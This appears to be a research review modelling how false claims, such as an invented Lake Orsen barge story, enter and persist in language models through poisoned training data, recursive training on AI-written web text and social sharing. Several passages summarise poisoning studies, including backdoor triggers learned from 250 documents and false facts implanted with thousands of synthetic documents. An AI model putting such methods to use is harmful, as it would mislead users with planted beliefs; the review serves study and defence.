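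During training, a model would keep the right answer over many checkpoints and then switch within a short stretch. When every passage was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with about 100,000 tokens, but their settings allow 1,024 tokens a step, or up to about a million in total. Each step contains four passages, so the lower figure would require passages to average 25 tokens, yet four of the five sample passages they print are longer than 50 words. The number of passages is clearer, at 4,000 over the 1,000 steps, or about 77 for each fact.

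All the training text in this experiment was about these 52 facts. When a developer updates a real model, passages about hockey pucks are mixed with billions on other subjects, and the model's weights keep changing to fit those too. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate what 10 per cent false text on a subject would do in ordinary training. Training on such concentrated text also seems to have damaged the models. Their performance on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell severely, and at later checkpoints models asked to justify a false answer produced repetitive fragments. A control run on text without false answers caused only a small drop, so the false answers caused most of the damage.

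When the researchers translated the questions into Russian, correct answers also became rarer, but the models gave unclear answers more often than the false one. A claim learned in English may therefore look weaker when an auditor tests for it in another language. Copying internal activity from an unaltered model into single layers of the altered one restored the correct preference in up to 56.8 per cent of cases, with the largest effect in the late layers. This helps to locate where the altered model's answer goes wrong, but it doesn't show that the model still held the correct fact, because the copied activity may have supplied the answer.

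### Share against count

A small percentage of a training corpus can be an enormous number of documents, so it matters whether a model needs a fixed share or a fixed number of copies to learn a false claim. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number determines whether models learn one kind of behaviour. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included a few documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but 100 were not enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens.

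A false fact differs from a trigger in one important way. The trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so no other document teaches the model a different continuation. If F passages continue a prompt with the false answer and T continue it with the true one, a model that fits its training text as closely as possible gives the false answer a probability of

F/(F + T)

For the trigger, T is zero and the probability is 1, however much unrelated text surrounds it. The pattern only has to appear often enough for the model to learn it. For "Who first walked on the Moon?", T is so large that 250 false passages would barely change the probability. A modeller therefore needs the count of false passages to judge whether the model learns the claim, and their share to judge how often it then states it. That share should be calculated only from passages on the same question, because text about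 cake recipes doesn't compete with passages about the barge.

We can partly test this with data from Graf and colleagues. They trained small models on web text mixed with passages that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how much more often the models then preferred the favoured company. They report results by the passages' share of the corpus, which we can convert into counts because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter.

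| Parameters | Biased text, share of corpus | Biased text, tokens | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Equal counts had similar effects even when the shares differed tenfold, while equal shares had quite different effects. This extends the result of Souly and colleagues from gibberish to preferences, although it rests on three pairs of companies and the larger models may simply learn faster. It doesn't extend the result to facts that the corpus contradicts, because few web pages answer a question such as whether Boeing is better than Airbus for cargo airlines, so little in the corpus would have taught the models the opposite.

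*Layer of Truth* comes closest to testing contradiction, but each fact had about 920 passages in total, so raising the share of false passages also raised their number. One comparison still suggests that true passages may weaken the effect of false ones. About 77 false passages per fact produced a visible shift when there were no true ones, whereas about 92 false passages among some 830 true ones left the false answer at 5 to 9 per cent. To separate the effects of share and number, an experiment could hold the false passages at, say, 500, vary the true ones from none to 5,000, and scatter both through ordinary web text.

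A model trained on equal numbers of true and false passages may still favour the true ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* reports on small models trained on two copies of each problem, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. A model that only matched frequencies would give the right answer a share of 50 per cent. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59 per cent when the errors were random, while the smallest models did no better than 50. When the errors followed a learnable rule, the right answer lost this advantage. Rumours that people garble in different ways may resemble the random errors, while a chatbot's mistake repeated across many pages is closer to the learnable kind, but nobody has tested this with claims about the world.

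The text around a false claim may also affect how readily a model learns it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. A model can therefore predict text better by tracking whether a document is reliable. On that reasoning, a model would learn the barge story more readily from an otherwise accurate hiking blog than from a site full of invented stories.

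Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found little sign of such an effect. Their documents worked equally well whether they cited well-known people and institutions, fictional ones or none. The researchers trained an existing 70-billion-parameter model on documents that told one detailed false story, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F. The model usually adopted the story after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and needed more when the story contradicted basic science. It mostly kept to the story when the researchers told it that its training had included something false.

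The probability that the model gave a story beforehand also predicted fairly well whether the model would learn it. This makes errors that begin with a chatbot more worrying, because a later model trained on similar text will probably give a high probability to whatever an earlier one invented.

The number of documents varies a great deal with what they teach:

| Work | What the documents taught | Documents | Text teaching the opposite |
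|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 were enough, 100 were not | None |
| Churina and colleagues | A wrong answer to a common question | About 77 per fact for a visible shift | The model's earlier training |
| Slocum and colleagues | A detailed false story | Usually 2,000 to 10,000 | The model's earlier training |
| Waight and colleagues | Favourable answers about Chinese politics | 6,400 for a large effect | The model's earlier training |

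In the last case, the retrained model's answer was more favourable than the original model's in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no change. Only the trigger experiment trained models from scratch. The others concentrated the documents at the end of training, when no later text could dilute them. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a different trigger, which made a model switch from English to German.

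Medical claims have the most obvious potential for harm. Alber, Yang and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* (2025) that they had implanted false medical information in a popular training corpus. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, reports that even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. Babatunde Carew, reviewing the study for JournalFeed, objects that it used only one training dataset. This matters because another dataset could contain far more or far less accurate medical text to contradict a false claim.

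Later training can hide much of what a model picks up from the web. After Graf and colleagues trained their models to follow instructions, the shift in the 709-million-parameter model fell from 17.6 points to 2.7 at the middle dose, but in the smallest model it fell only from 9.5 to 5.5. The modeller should test both the finished chatbot, which users talk to, and the base model, which the developer may use to build its next product.

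### What to estimate

To predict whether a future model will repeat a claim from its weights, the modeller needs to know how many copies of the claim and of the correct statement are in the corpus, and how much text the corpus contains on the subject overall. The following example uses invented page counts and assumes that 5 per cent of each kind of page reaches the corpus.

| Situation | False pages | True pages | False copies in corpus | True copies in corpus | False share |
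|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Orsen, the story on a few blogs | 40 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Lake Orsen, after automated sites copy it | 10,000 | 10 | 500 | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| The same, after many corrections | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Moon landings | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 500 | 50,000 | 1% |

With two copies, the false share is already 80 per cent, but the model will probably learn nothing reliable about Lake Orsen and will guess when asked. Retrieval is the greater danger at that stage. With 500 copies, the model may well learn the story, and almost nothing in the corpus contradicts it. For answers about the Moon, 500 copies make little difference.

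Researchers can count copies of a false claim directly in corpora that developers have published. Waight and colleagues looked for shared sequences of five words, which finds text that sites copy verbatim but misses a story that a chatbot has reworded. Searching for "Lake Orsen" near "barge" would find the reworded versions, but also the council's statement that no barge ever sank there. Someone has to read a sample of the matches to decide whether each one repeats or denies the claim. Snoswell and colleagues face the same difficulty, since a search for "vegetative electron microscopy" now finds their own article about the error.

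Most commercial corpora are closed, so the modeller has to guess what proportion of pages pass the filters. If it is 1 per cent instead of 5, only 100 of the 10,000 copied pages reach the corpus, which was too few even for the uncontradicted trigger. The false share stays the same if the filters treat both kinds of page alike, but they may well not. A filter that scores pages for quality could keep the council's notice and drop most of the automated sites, or it could drop the notice for being too short.

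## Modelling the loop in which AI systems train on AI-written web text

Suppose a new chatbot has learned the barge story from 500 copied pages. People use the chatbot to write hotel descriptions and travel guides, some of which mention the barge, and the next developer collects these pages along with the old ones. Whether the story grows or fades depends on how much of the new corpus AI systems wrote and on what the rest contains. Most research on this loop concerns the general quality of models, and very little follows a single claim.

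### Replacing human text or adding to it

Model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety over generations of models, depends heavily on whether AI-written text replaces the earlier training data or is added to it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, whose 2024 paper in *Nature* made the term widely known, trained each model on the previous model's output and discarded the earlier text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead kept the original human data and added each model's output to it. According to Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Gerstgrasser's team showed that collapse is not inevitable for linear models trained this way.

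Suppose every generation of models writes as much text as people wrote at the start. If the new text replaces the old, no human text is left after one round. If the new text is added to the old, the human share of the corpus falls to half after one round and a tenth after nine, but never reaches zero.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tested both assumptions on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, using simple models that predict each word from the two before it. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human text it hasn't seen.

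| Training text in each generation | Rare words left after 12 generations | Perplexity, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 7.7 |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 1.3 |

The web lies closer to the lower rows, since archives keep old pages and people go on writing new ones. Wang, Niu and Li analyse this situation. In their model, every round adds a fixed amount of human text and a fixed amount of AI text, and the next model trains on everything so far. Under fairly mild assumptions, the distance between what the model generates and what people write shrinks at least as fast as

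t^(−min(p, α))

up to a constant factor. Here t is the number of rounds, α is the human share of the new text, and p measures how quickly the same method would learn from human text alone. If p is 0.5 and people write 65 per cent of new text, this expression falls to a quarter of its first-round value after 16 rounds. If people write only 25 per cent, it falls to a half. AI text can therefore slow learning a great deal without reversing it.

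The guarantee is about resemblance to human text, which can itself be wrong. Wang, Niu and Li also prove that if the human text has a fixed bias, the models converge to the biased version. If hikers keep repeating the barge story on their own blogs, the loop preserves it, even as the models come to resemble human text more closely.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) is more pessimistic, describing collapse as inevitable without real data, able to begin with a small proportion of synthetic data, and hard to reverse. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers still dispute the definition of "collapse". A small share of AI text can make a model worse than one trained only on human text without making every generation worse than the last.

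### Loss of variety and the survival of one claim

Collapse mainly removes what is rare, and on most subjects false claims are rare. In the extreme case Xie and Hu describe, a loop with no human text, the models end up generating a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of surviving equals its initial probability. If a model gives the barge as the reason for the swimming ban 80 per cent of the time, there is an 80 per cent chance that the loop ends with models that give only that reason. If 1 per cent of its statements about the Moon landings are false, there is a 99 per cent chance that a true one survives. The same process would usually make an error in a data void permanent and erase one on a well-covered subject.

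A false claim can also become fixed while variety stays high. Ten thousand differently worded pages about the barge would score well on the usual measures of variety, such as the number of distinct word sequences. A modeller who tracked only those measures would miss the problem.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters to answer medical questions from a supplied passage. They then trained each model for three more generations on its own answers, and a control group repeatedly on the original human answers. For a measure closer to accuracy, they checked what proportion of the diseases and chemicals named in an answer also appeared in the passage.

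For the larger model, this proportion fell by 24 percentage points over the recursive generations and rose by 9 points in the control group. Its average answer also grew from 42 to 60 words, while the control group's shrank from 43 to 38. Bhandari and Lingthep found no increase in repetition, but their settings prevented the models from repeating any three-token sequence, so the measure could hardly have risen. A name that is missing from the passage may still be correct. The experiment is therefore evidence that unsupported detail accumulates, but it doesn't establish whether the same false detail returns in each generation.

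### How much new web text AI systems write

Any model of the loop needs an estimate of the share of new text that comes from AI systems. The AI-written share of all pages now online is lower, because most pages are older than ChatGPT, so a modeller has to distinguish between the two figures.

Jonas Dolezal and colleagues classified roughly 35 per cent of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, according to their abstract in drwebdomain.blog's *New Research* (2026). The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes their data as a representative sample of English-language sites from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

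The other measurement comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda et al., 2026), which found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 per cent of 10,000 English pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, says that 10 to 15 per cent of the pages in a crawl carry a publication date. Among the July pages dated after ChatGPT's release, 35 per cent showed signs of AI authorship. The 10 and 35 per cent figures are consistent if about 29 per cent of the pages are newer than ChatGPT.

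The agreement between the two measurements is partly a coincidence. Pew's figure covers every dated page since November 2022, including those from early 2023, when there was little AI text. If that figure is right, the share among pages published in 2026 is probably higher. Dated pages aren't a random sample, and news sites and blogs may be more likely than shops to date their pages. Both studies also count pages that a person wrote and an AI system edited heavily. For new English text, 35 per cent is a reasonable starting value, but it doesn't measure how many of those pages contain a claim that an AI system invented.

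Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, made the most careful estimate for all pages. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. For each snapshot, they chose domains according to how well other sites link to them, to include enough of the few heavily linked domains to study, and then picked pages at random within each domain. They ran two detectors and corrected the estimates for false alarms, using pages from before 2022, and for misses, using four collections of text of known origin.

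The result for August 2026 is 24 per cent, with an uncertainty of about one point either way. The share rose by 4.6 points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. It also varies a great deal between kinds of page:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com domains | 29.5% |
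| .gov domains | 5.8% |
| Most heavily linked domains | 11.6% |
| Least linked domains | 27.5% |

The figure for English-only pages is more than three times Pew's, although both studies used Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters, which are often menus and login screens, and this raises their percentage. They also corrected for AI text that the detectors missed. These choices probably account for at least part of the gap, so a modeller should run the loop with both values.

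Small blogs and automated travel sites may be nearly the only sites that mention Lake Orsen, and they belong to the little-linked domains, the group with the most AI text.

### Corpora and models that infect each other

Wang applies the SIR model to two populations at once. A corpus can be clean, contaminated or cleaned, and so can a model. Contaminated models add AI text to corpora, and contaminated corpora spoil the models that train on them. The contaminated groups change according to

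dI_D/dt = βD × (I_M/N_M) × S_D − (γD + μD) × I_D

dI_M/dt = βM × (I_D/N_D) × S_M − (γM + μM) × I_M

where D stands for corpora (data) and M for models, S counts the clean ones, I the contaminated ones and N all of them. The six rates are per month.

| Rate | Meaning | Baseline | Where Wang gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| βD | Corpora become contaminated | 0.216 | Growth of AI text, plus γD and μD |
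| γD | Developers clean corpora | 0.099 | Detectors catch about 85% and cover about 12% of platforms |
| μD | Corpora go out of use | 0.020 | Assumption |
| βM | Models become contaminated | 0.340 | Frequency of retraining times the share of web data |
| γM | Developers retrain models on clean data | 0.060 | Estimate |
| μM | Developers retire models | 0.030 | Assumption |

The baseline has 250 corpora and 100 models in the long run. At the start, a contaminated corpus contaminates 0.136 models a month and stays contaminated for 8.4 months, so it contaminates 1.14 models in all. A contaminated model contaminates 0.54 corpora a month for 11.1 months, or 6 corpora. One contaminated corpus therefore leads to 1.14 × 6 = 6.86 others after a full trip round the loop. Since the trip has two steps, R0 is the square root of that number:

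R0 = √(βD × βM / [(γD + μD)(γM + μM)]) = √(0.07344 / 0.01071) = 2.62

Detection alone would bring R0 down to 1 if γD + μD reached 0.07344/0.09, or 0.816. This would require γD to rise about eightfold, from 0.099 to about 0.80 a month. Developers would then clean a contaminated corpus after less than six weeks on average, compared with ten months at the baseline.

Wang also calculates that contamination would die out if about 62 per cent of the system were protected, using the vaccination formula 1 − 1/R0. This assumes that protection lowers both βD and βM. If developers keep some models permanently clean but the corpora remain as exposed as before, only one of the two falls, and developers would have to protect 1 − 1/R0², or 85 per cent, of the models.

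### What the calibration can support

Wang presents the baseline as an illustration, with optimistic and pessimistic scenarios that give R0 values of 1.10 and 6.63. But the method almost guarantees an R0 above 1. It sets βD equal to the observed growth of AI text plus the removal rates, so any growth makes contamination faster than removal. Even with no growth, βD would equal γD + μD and R0 would be √(0.340/0.09), or 1.94. R0 would fall below 1 only if AI text shrank by more than 8 per cent a month.

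The method also uses a growth formula from a one-population model. With the baseline rates, contamination in the two-layer model initially grows at a rate of 0.167 a month, compared with only 0.098 in the data used to set those rates. Choosing βD so that the two-layer model matches the data gives βD = 0.12 and R0 = 1.95.

The data are also doubtful. In Wang's series, AI text makes up 55 per cent of web text in January 2025 and 74 per cent in April, though the April figure is extrapolated. At the growth rate fitted to this series, AI text would have passed 100 per cent of web text in July 2025. Estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply an AI share of about 11 per cent of all pages in January 2025, and Dolezal and colleagues found a share of 35 per cent among new sites by the middle of that year.

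Better data would not remove the main difficulty. AI text becomes more common as more people publish what chatbots write, and this would happen even if every chatbot had trained only on human text. The growth of AI text therefore can't be used to estimate an R0 for the loop. That would repeat the mistake of counting seeds as reposts on a larger scale, because the growth doesn't measure how often contaminated corpora produce contaminated models.

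The removal rate is a guess. Wang multiplies the detectors' success rate by the proportion of platforms that use them. Neither number is measured per unit of time, but the equations use the result as a monthly rate. If we treat it as a yearly rate instead and repeat the calibration, R0 rises to about 4.1. Wang ranks detection as the most influential parameter, partly because Wang lets it vary more than twelvefold and βD only sevenfold. At the baseline, cutting βD by a tenth lowers R0 by 5 per cent, while raising γD by a tenth lowers it by 4 per cent.

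Finally, the equations can't predict whether a single claim will persist, since a corpus that counts as clean may still contain the hiking blog. If R0 were below 1, heavily AI-written corpora would become rarer, but the barge story could keep spreading in the clean ones.

Wang also ran the loop with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. In each generation, a fresh copy of GPT-2 trained on 2,000 text samples. The previous generation's model wrote a fixed share of these samples, and the rest were new human text from Wikipedia.

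| AI-written share of training text | Perplexity at the start | Perplexity after seven more generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| 25% | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| 50% | 33.5 | 35.9 |
| 75% | 33.5 | 38.6 |
| 100% | 33.5 | 126.9 |

Even when only a quarter of the training text was human-written, it prevented most of the damage. In the mixed runs, most of the damage that remained appeared in the first generation. When half the text was human-written, perplexity was 1.9 points above the control after one generation and 2.4 above it after seven. A second set of runs on Shakespeare followed the same pattern, with a larger rise when all the text was AI-written.

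These runs agree with Le's results on Darwin, but they don't test the epidemic model. Wang fixed the AI-written share by hand in every generation, so contamination could not spread or die out. Every generation also started from the same copy of GPT-2, pretrained on human text.

Another test compared one model writing all the AI text with several models sharing the work. When all the training text was AI-written, perplexity rose by 87.6 points with one model and 85.6 with five. When half of it was AI-written, there was no detectable difference, so having many AI companies offers little protection in itself.

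### A loop that runs through people

In Wang's equations people play no part, although they write most new text and often repeat what chatbots tell them. Bos and Bosi put them in the middle of the loop. To their equation for errors in people's beliefs, they add a second one for retraining:

next e = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)αe + (1 − δ)μq

next q = (1 − s)q + se

As before, e is the average error in people's beliefs, q the error in AI output, μ the share of people's information that comes from AI, δ the share of error that checking or forgetting removes, and α the amplification. The new parameter s is the weight that each round of retraining gives to what is circulating in society.

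At the border between growth and decline, e and q both stay constant. The second equation then gives q = e, whatever the value of s. Putting q = e into the first equation gives the condition for errors to die out:

(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] < 1

With α = 1.2 and μ = 0.3, the expression in square brackets is 1.14. If checking removes 10 per cent of the error in each round (δ = 0.10), the result is 1.026 and errors grow. If it removes 15 per cent, the result is 0.969 and errors shrink. The tipping point is about 12 per cent.

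The weight s affects only the speed. At δ = 0.10 and s = 0.1, errors grow by 0.7 per cent a round and take about 94 rounds to double. At s = 0.5 they take about 41 rounds. Bos and Bosi don't fix the length of a round, so doubling could take a few years or a century.

Errors can grow only if α is above 1, meaning people must make errors worse as they pass them on. With δ = 0.10 and μ = 0.3, α has to exceed 1.16. Nobody has measured α, so it is unknown whether the real system is near its tipping point. The equations also hold only for small errors, so they can't describe the "informational collapse" that Bos and Bosi warn about, in which errors become large.

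Bos and Bosi then add a filter that removes a share κ of the AI error before people see it. The condition becomes

(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + (1 − κ)μ] < 1

and the table gives the smallest filter that satisfies it when α = 1.2 and δ = 0.10.

| Share of information from AI (μ) | Growth factor without a filter | Filter needed (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.062 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 1.044 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 1.026 | 10% |
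| 0.4 | 1.008 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | None |

The filter needed becomes weaker as people rely more on AI. Bos and Bosi conclude the opposite for the case where errors would die out without AI, meaning α(1 − δ) is below 1. But in that case their formula gives a negative κ for every μ, so no filter is needed. The growth factor is a weighted average of α(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, which are both below 1, so it is also below 1.

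This happens because, in the equations, people amplify errors by α, while an AI system passes on the average error without amplifying it. Moving people's attention from each other to a chatbot therefore reduces the amplification. This is not a good reason for optimism, because the equations have no term for errors that a chatbot invents, and the barge story began as such an error.

If each round of retraining adds a new error c to q, the system with δ = 0.15 remains stable, but e settles at about 8.2 × c/s instead of zero. With s = 0.5, the permanent error in people's beliefs would be about 16 times the error that the AI systems add in each round. The permanent error grows quickly as the growth factor approaches 1, so a modeller who finds a factor below 1 should still check how far below it is.

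Bos and Bosi show that if people in a social network mostly listen to others like themselves, errors within a cluster fade more slowly but the tipping point does not move. As in Wang's model, e summarises all of people's beliefs, so it could fall while the barge story survives.

### Several models on one simulated web

Repeatedly retraining large models is expensive, so some researchers instead let models read from and write to a shared store of text. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrency, some favourable and some not. Three models, made by Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, each read a random half of the posts and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin. The researchers added one answer from each model to the store and repeated the process for 60 rounds, after which nine in ten posts were AI-written.

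The comparison of the models used a list of numbers to represent each answer's meaning. The total distance between the three models' average answers fell from about 20 to about 5. Each model's own answers also became almost identical to one another.

Some of this convergence would have happened with human posts. The models read half of the store in each round, which meant 10 posts at the start and about 100 at the end, and two random samples of 100 resemble each other more than two samples of 10. A control group whose store grew with human posts would separate the effect of larger samples from the effect of AI-written posts. The models also kept their original weights, so the experiment is better evidence about retrieval than about retraining. A question about the future of Bitcoin has no known answer, so the models could have converged on a truth or a falsehood.

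The experiment still matters for the barge story because someone may check the story by asking a second chatbot. If all three chatbots draw on the same web pages, their agreement adds little evidence.

### Copying facts from generation to generation

Le's work comes closest to following individual claims. It treats a series of models as a population that learns by copying, as anthropologists do when they study skills and customs, and distinguishes two ways copying loses knowledge. Imperfect copying can lose rare knowledge even if the world stays the same, while perfect copying can pass on knowledge that is out of date because the world has changed.

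To study outdated copies, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and wrote sentences such as "X lives in Y". Some people appeared hundreds of times in the text and others about once. Between generations, each person moved with a fixed probability. Le then trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on a mixture of text from the previous generation and new sentences that gave people's current cities.

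Le ran two versions, one in which every generation restarted from the original pretrained weights and one in which each generation continued from the previous generation's weights. The results below are for 30 per cent fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10.

| Chance that a person moves | Version | Correct city | Outdated city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Restarted | 19% | 0% |
| 0% | Continued | 65% | 0% |
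| 40% | Restarted | 12% | 8% |
| 40% | Continued | 28% | 21% |

Continuing training from old weights helped the models retain facts, including outdated ones. Developers who update an existing model may therefore carry an old error forward even if the new training text does not contain it.

An outdated address behaves much like a claim that someone has corrected. People now write the right answer, while the models' own text still contains the wrong one. Le's equation for outdated answers can therefore be used to estimate how long a corrected error lasts. If no new errors arise, the share of such errors that the models still repeat is multiplied in each generation by

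(1 − φ) × σ

where φ is the chance that fresh human text supplies the right answer and σ is the chance that the previous model's text passes on what that model had learned. For a well-covered subject, suppose φ is 0.5 and σ is 0.9. The factor is 0.45, and of 100 corrected errors about two are left after five generations. For subjects like Lake Orsen, where fresh text seldom mentions the facts, suppose φ is 0.02. The factor is then 0.88, and about 53 of the 100 are left. An entrenched error needs no R0 above 1. It only needs a subject on which few people write.

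The equation has some support. Le measured φ and σ in runs where nobody moved, then used them to predict the share of outdated answers in runs where people did. The predictions were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points for people who appeared a few times in the text and 2.5 for those who appeared about once. The equation failed for the most frequently mentioned people and for models that continued from old weights. Applying it to the barge story is a further step, because the outdated addresses in Le's runs were once true and had appeared in human text, whereas only a chatbot and its readers ever supported the barge story.

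An earlier version of Le's paper described both kinds of loss with a single fitted rate. That version seemed to predict the final results well, but Le now attributes this to two errors that cancelled out. It assumed that 30 per cent fresh text would supply 30 per cent of the rare words, when on Darwin's book the fresh text supplied 40 per cent, and it was also wrong about how much copying preserved. Other models of this loop could have the same fault, since most have several unknown rates and only one or two observed totals to fit them to.

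Filters can make the loop worse. When Le kept only the half of the AI text to which the generating model assigned the highest probability, OPT-125m's training text retained 5 per cent of its rare words, compared with 57 per cent when Le kept a random half. Such a filter favours common text, so it would tend to keep a widely copied barge story and drop an unusual correction.

The remaining question is who writes the fresh text. Le assumes that finding something out costs a person a share c of what a right answer is worth, and that asking a chatbot costs almost nothing. If chatbots are more accurate than 1 − c, more people ask them, fewer people find things out, and models trained on what people write get worse. If chatbots are less accurate than that, people go back to finding things out themselves. Accuracy therefore settles at 1 − c, or 70 per cent when c is 0.3.

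In that example, if 5 per cent of facts change in each generation and copies are perfect, at least 12 per cent of the text must come from people who found out the facts for themselves. If AI systems publish 35 per cent of new text directly, those people must make up 19 per cent of the population. The share of text they must write rises to 32 per cent if a model always gives the answer that most of its training text supports, because texts stating the new fact then have to outnumber those stating the old one before the answer changes.

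Le contrasts this with simulations by Collins and colleagues, in which people learn from an AI system that follows the population's average but models don't train on one another's text. In both accounts, people do better if they check an answer and look for themselves when it is wrong. In Le's example, checking at a cost of 0.05 raises the average benefit from 0.70 to 0.93, and what the checkers write is correct. Le derived this from the model's equations and simulations and did not test it on real users. For this to work at Lake Orsen, visitors would have to be able to check the story easily with the council, and enough of them would have to write down what they learn.

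## Choosing interventions on social platforms

A platform can't change a chatbot's answers to visitors to Lake Orsen, but it can affect how the story spreads once they post it. The average total number of postings is seeds / (1 − R), so a platform can try to reduce either the seeds or R. R is the number of people who see a posting, times the share of them who might ever repost it, times the probability that each of those people does.

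| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Removing posts, limiting how much one account can post | Seeds (removal also ends the post's own reposts) |
| Downranking, or showing a post to fewer people | Viewers per posting |
| Notes, labels, prompts before sharing | Chance that a viewer reposts |
| Advance warnings | Share of viewers who might repost, the susceptible group |

Cutting the number of seeds by a fraction c leaves a fraction 1 − c of the postings, while cutting R by the same fraction leaves (1 − R)/(1 − (1 − c)R). For a 20 per cent cut, the two interventions prevent equal numbers of postings when R is 0.56, and for very small cuts this break-even value is 0.5. When R is lower, reducing seeds prevents more postings. The estimates of R for Twitter cascades (0.23, 0.46 and 0.90) include values above and below break-even, so a modeller needs R for the claim in question before recommending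 either intervention.

Account limits work when a few accounts post most of the seeds. They would not stop 1,000 visitors from each posting the barge story once. Removal is also unlikely for a story like this. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026), the company removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes.

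### What a note does to one post

The best evidence on these measures concerns Community Notes. In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,074 posts from March to June 2023, starting when a contributor first proposed a note. They recorded each post's reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes for three weeks. X displayed a note on 6,753 of the posts because raters found the note helpful.

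Nobody can observe how a noted post would have spread without its note, so the researchers estimated this from posts whose proposed notes never reached the public. For each noted post, they built a weighted average of these other posts that matched its history up to the moment the note appeared. The estimated effect of the note is the difference between the post and this average over the next 48 hours. When they repeated the analysis as if each note had arrived an hour earlier, they found no effect in that hour, as expected.

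After a note appeared, a post gained 45.7 per cent fewer reposts than its substitute, 43.5 per cent fewer likes and 14.0 per cent fewer views. Over the post's whole life the reductions were only 11.4, 13.0 and 5.7 per cent, because much of the activity came before the note. The two sets of figures are linked by

lifetime cut = share of activity still to come × cut after the note

If half of a post's reposts come before the note, a 46 per cent cut in later reposts removes 23 per cent of the total. The average cut of 11.4 per cent in total reposts implies that about three-quarters had already happened before the note appeared.

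| Note appeared after | Cut in later reposts | Cut in lifetime reposts | Implied share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.4% | 24.7% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 43.3% | 11.9% | 27% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.4% | 4.2% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 1.5% | 0.03% | 2% |

In the slowest group, views after the note rose by 11.5 per cent and replies by 20.7 per cent, so a late note may draw attention to a post that people had stopped reading.

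For a model, the most useful number is the fall in reposts per view. Later reposts fell to 54.3 per cent of what they would have been and later views to 86.0 per cent, so each view led to about 37 per cent fewer reposts. This is close to the 25 to 34 per cent fall in individual decisions to like or repost that X found in its own randomised test. A modeller can lower the chance of reposting by about a third from the hour the note appears, and let the fall in views result from the fall in reposts.

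Notes also changed the shape of cascades. Among posts that gained the same number of reposts after the note appeared, noted posts spread less deeply and were less structurally viral than their substitutes, but spread just as broadly. A note therefore seems to deter people who meet the post through a chain of reposts more than those who follow its author. Slaughter and colleagues suggest this is because people close to the author share the author's views or feel more loyalty. The finding depends on reconstructed trees, though both groups' trees were reconstructed in the same way.

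The method matches posts by engagement, not content, so it can confuse a note's effect with that of outside events. If a news report debunks a story, raters may find the note helpful just as people lose interest in the post, and the estimate would attribute the whole loss of interest to the note. The measurements also track posts rather than claims, and someone who sees the note on one post about the barge can still see the story in another. X has since begun automatically attaching notes to other posts with the same image or link, but this doesn't help when visitors write the story in their own words.

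### Why the roll-out seemed to change nothing

Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no significant reduction. They compared 30,267 English tweets from before and after X made notes visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022 and worldwide that December.

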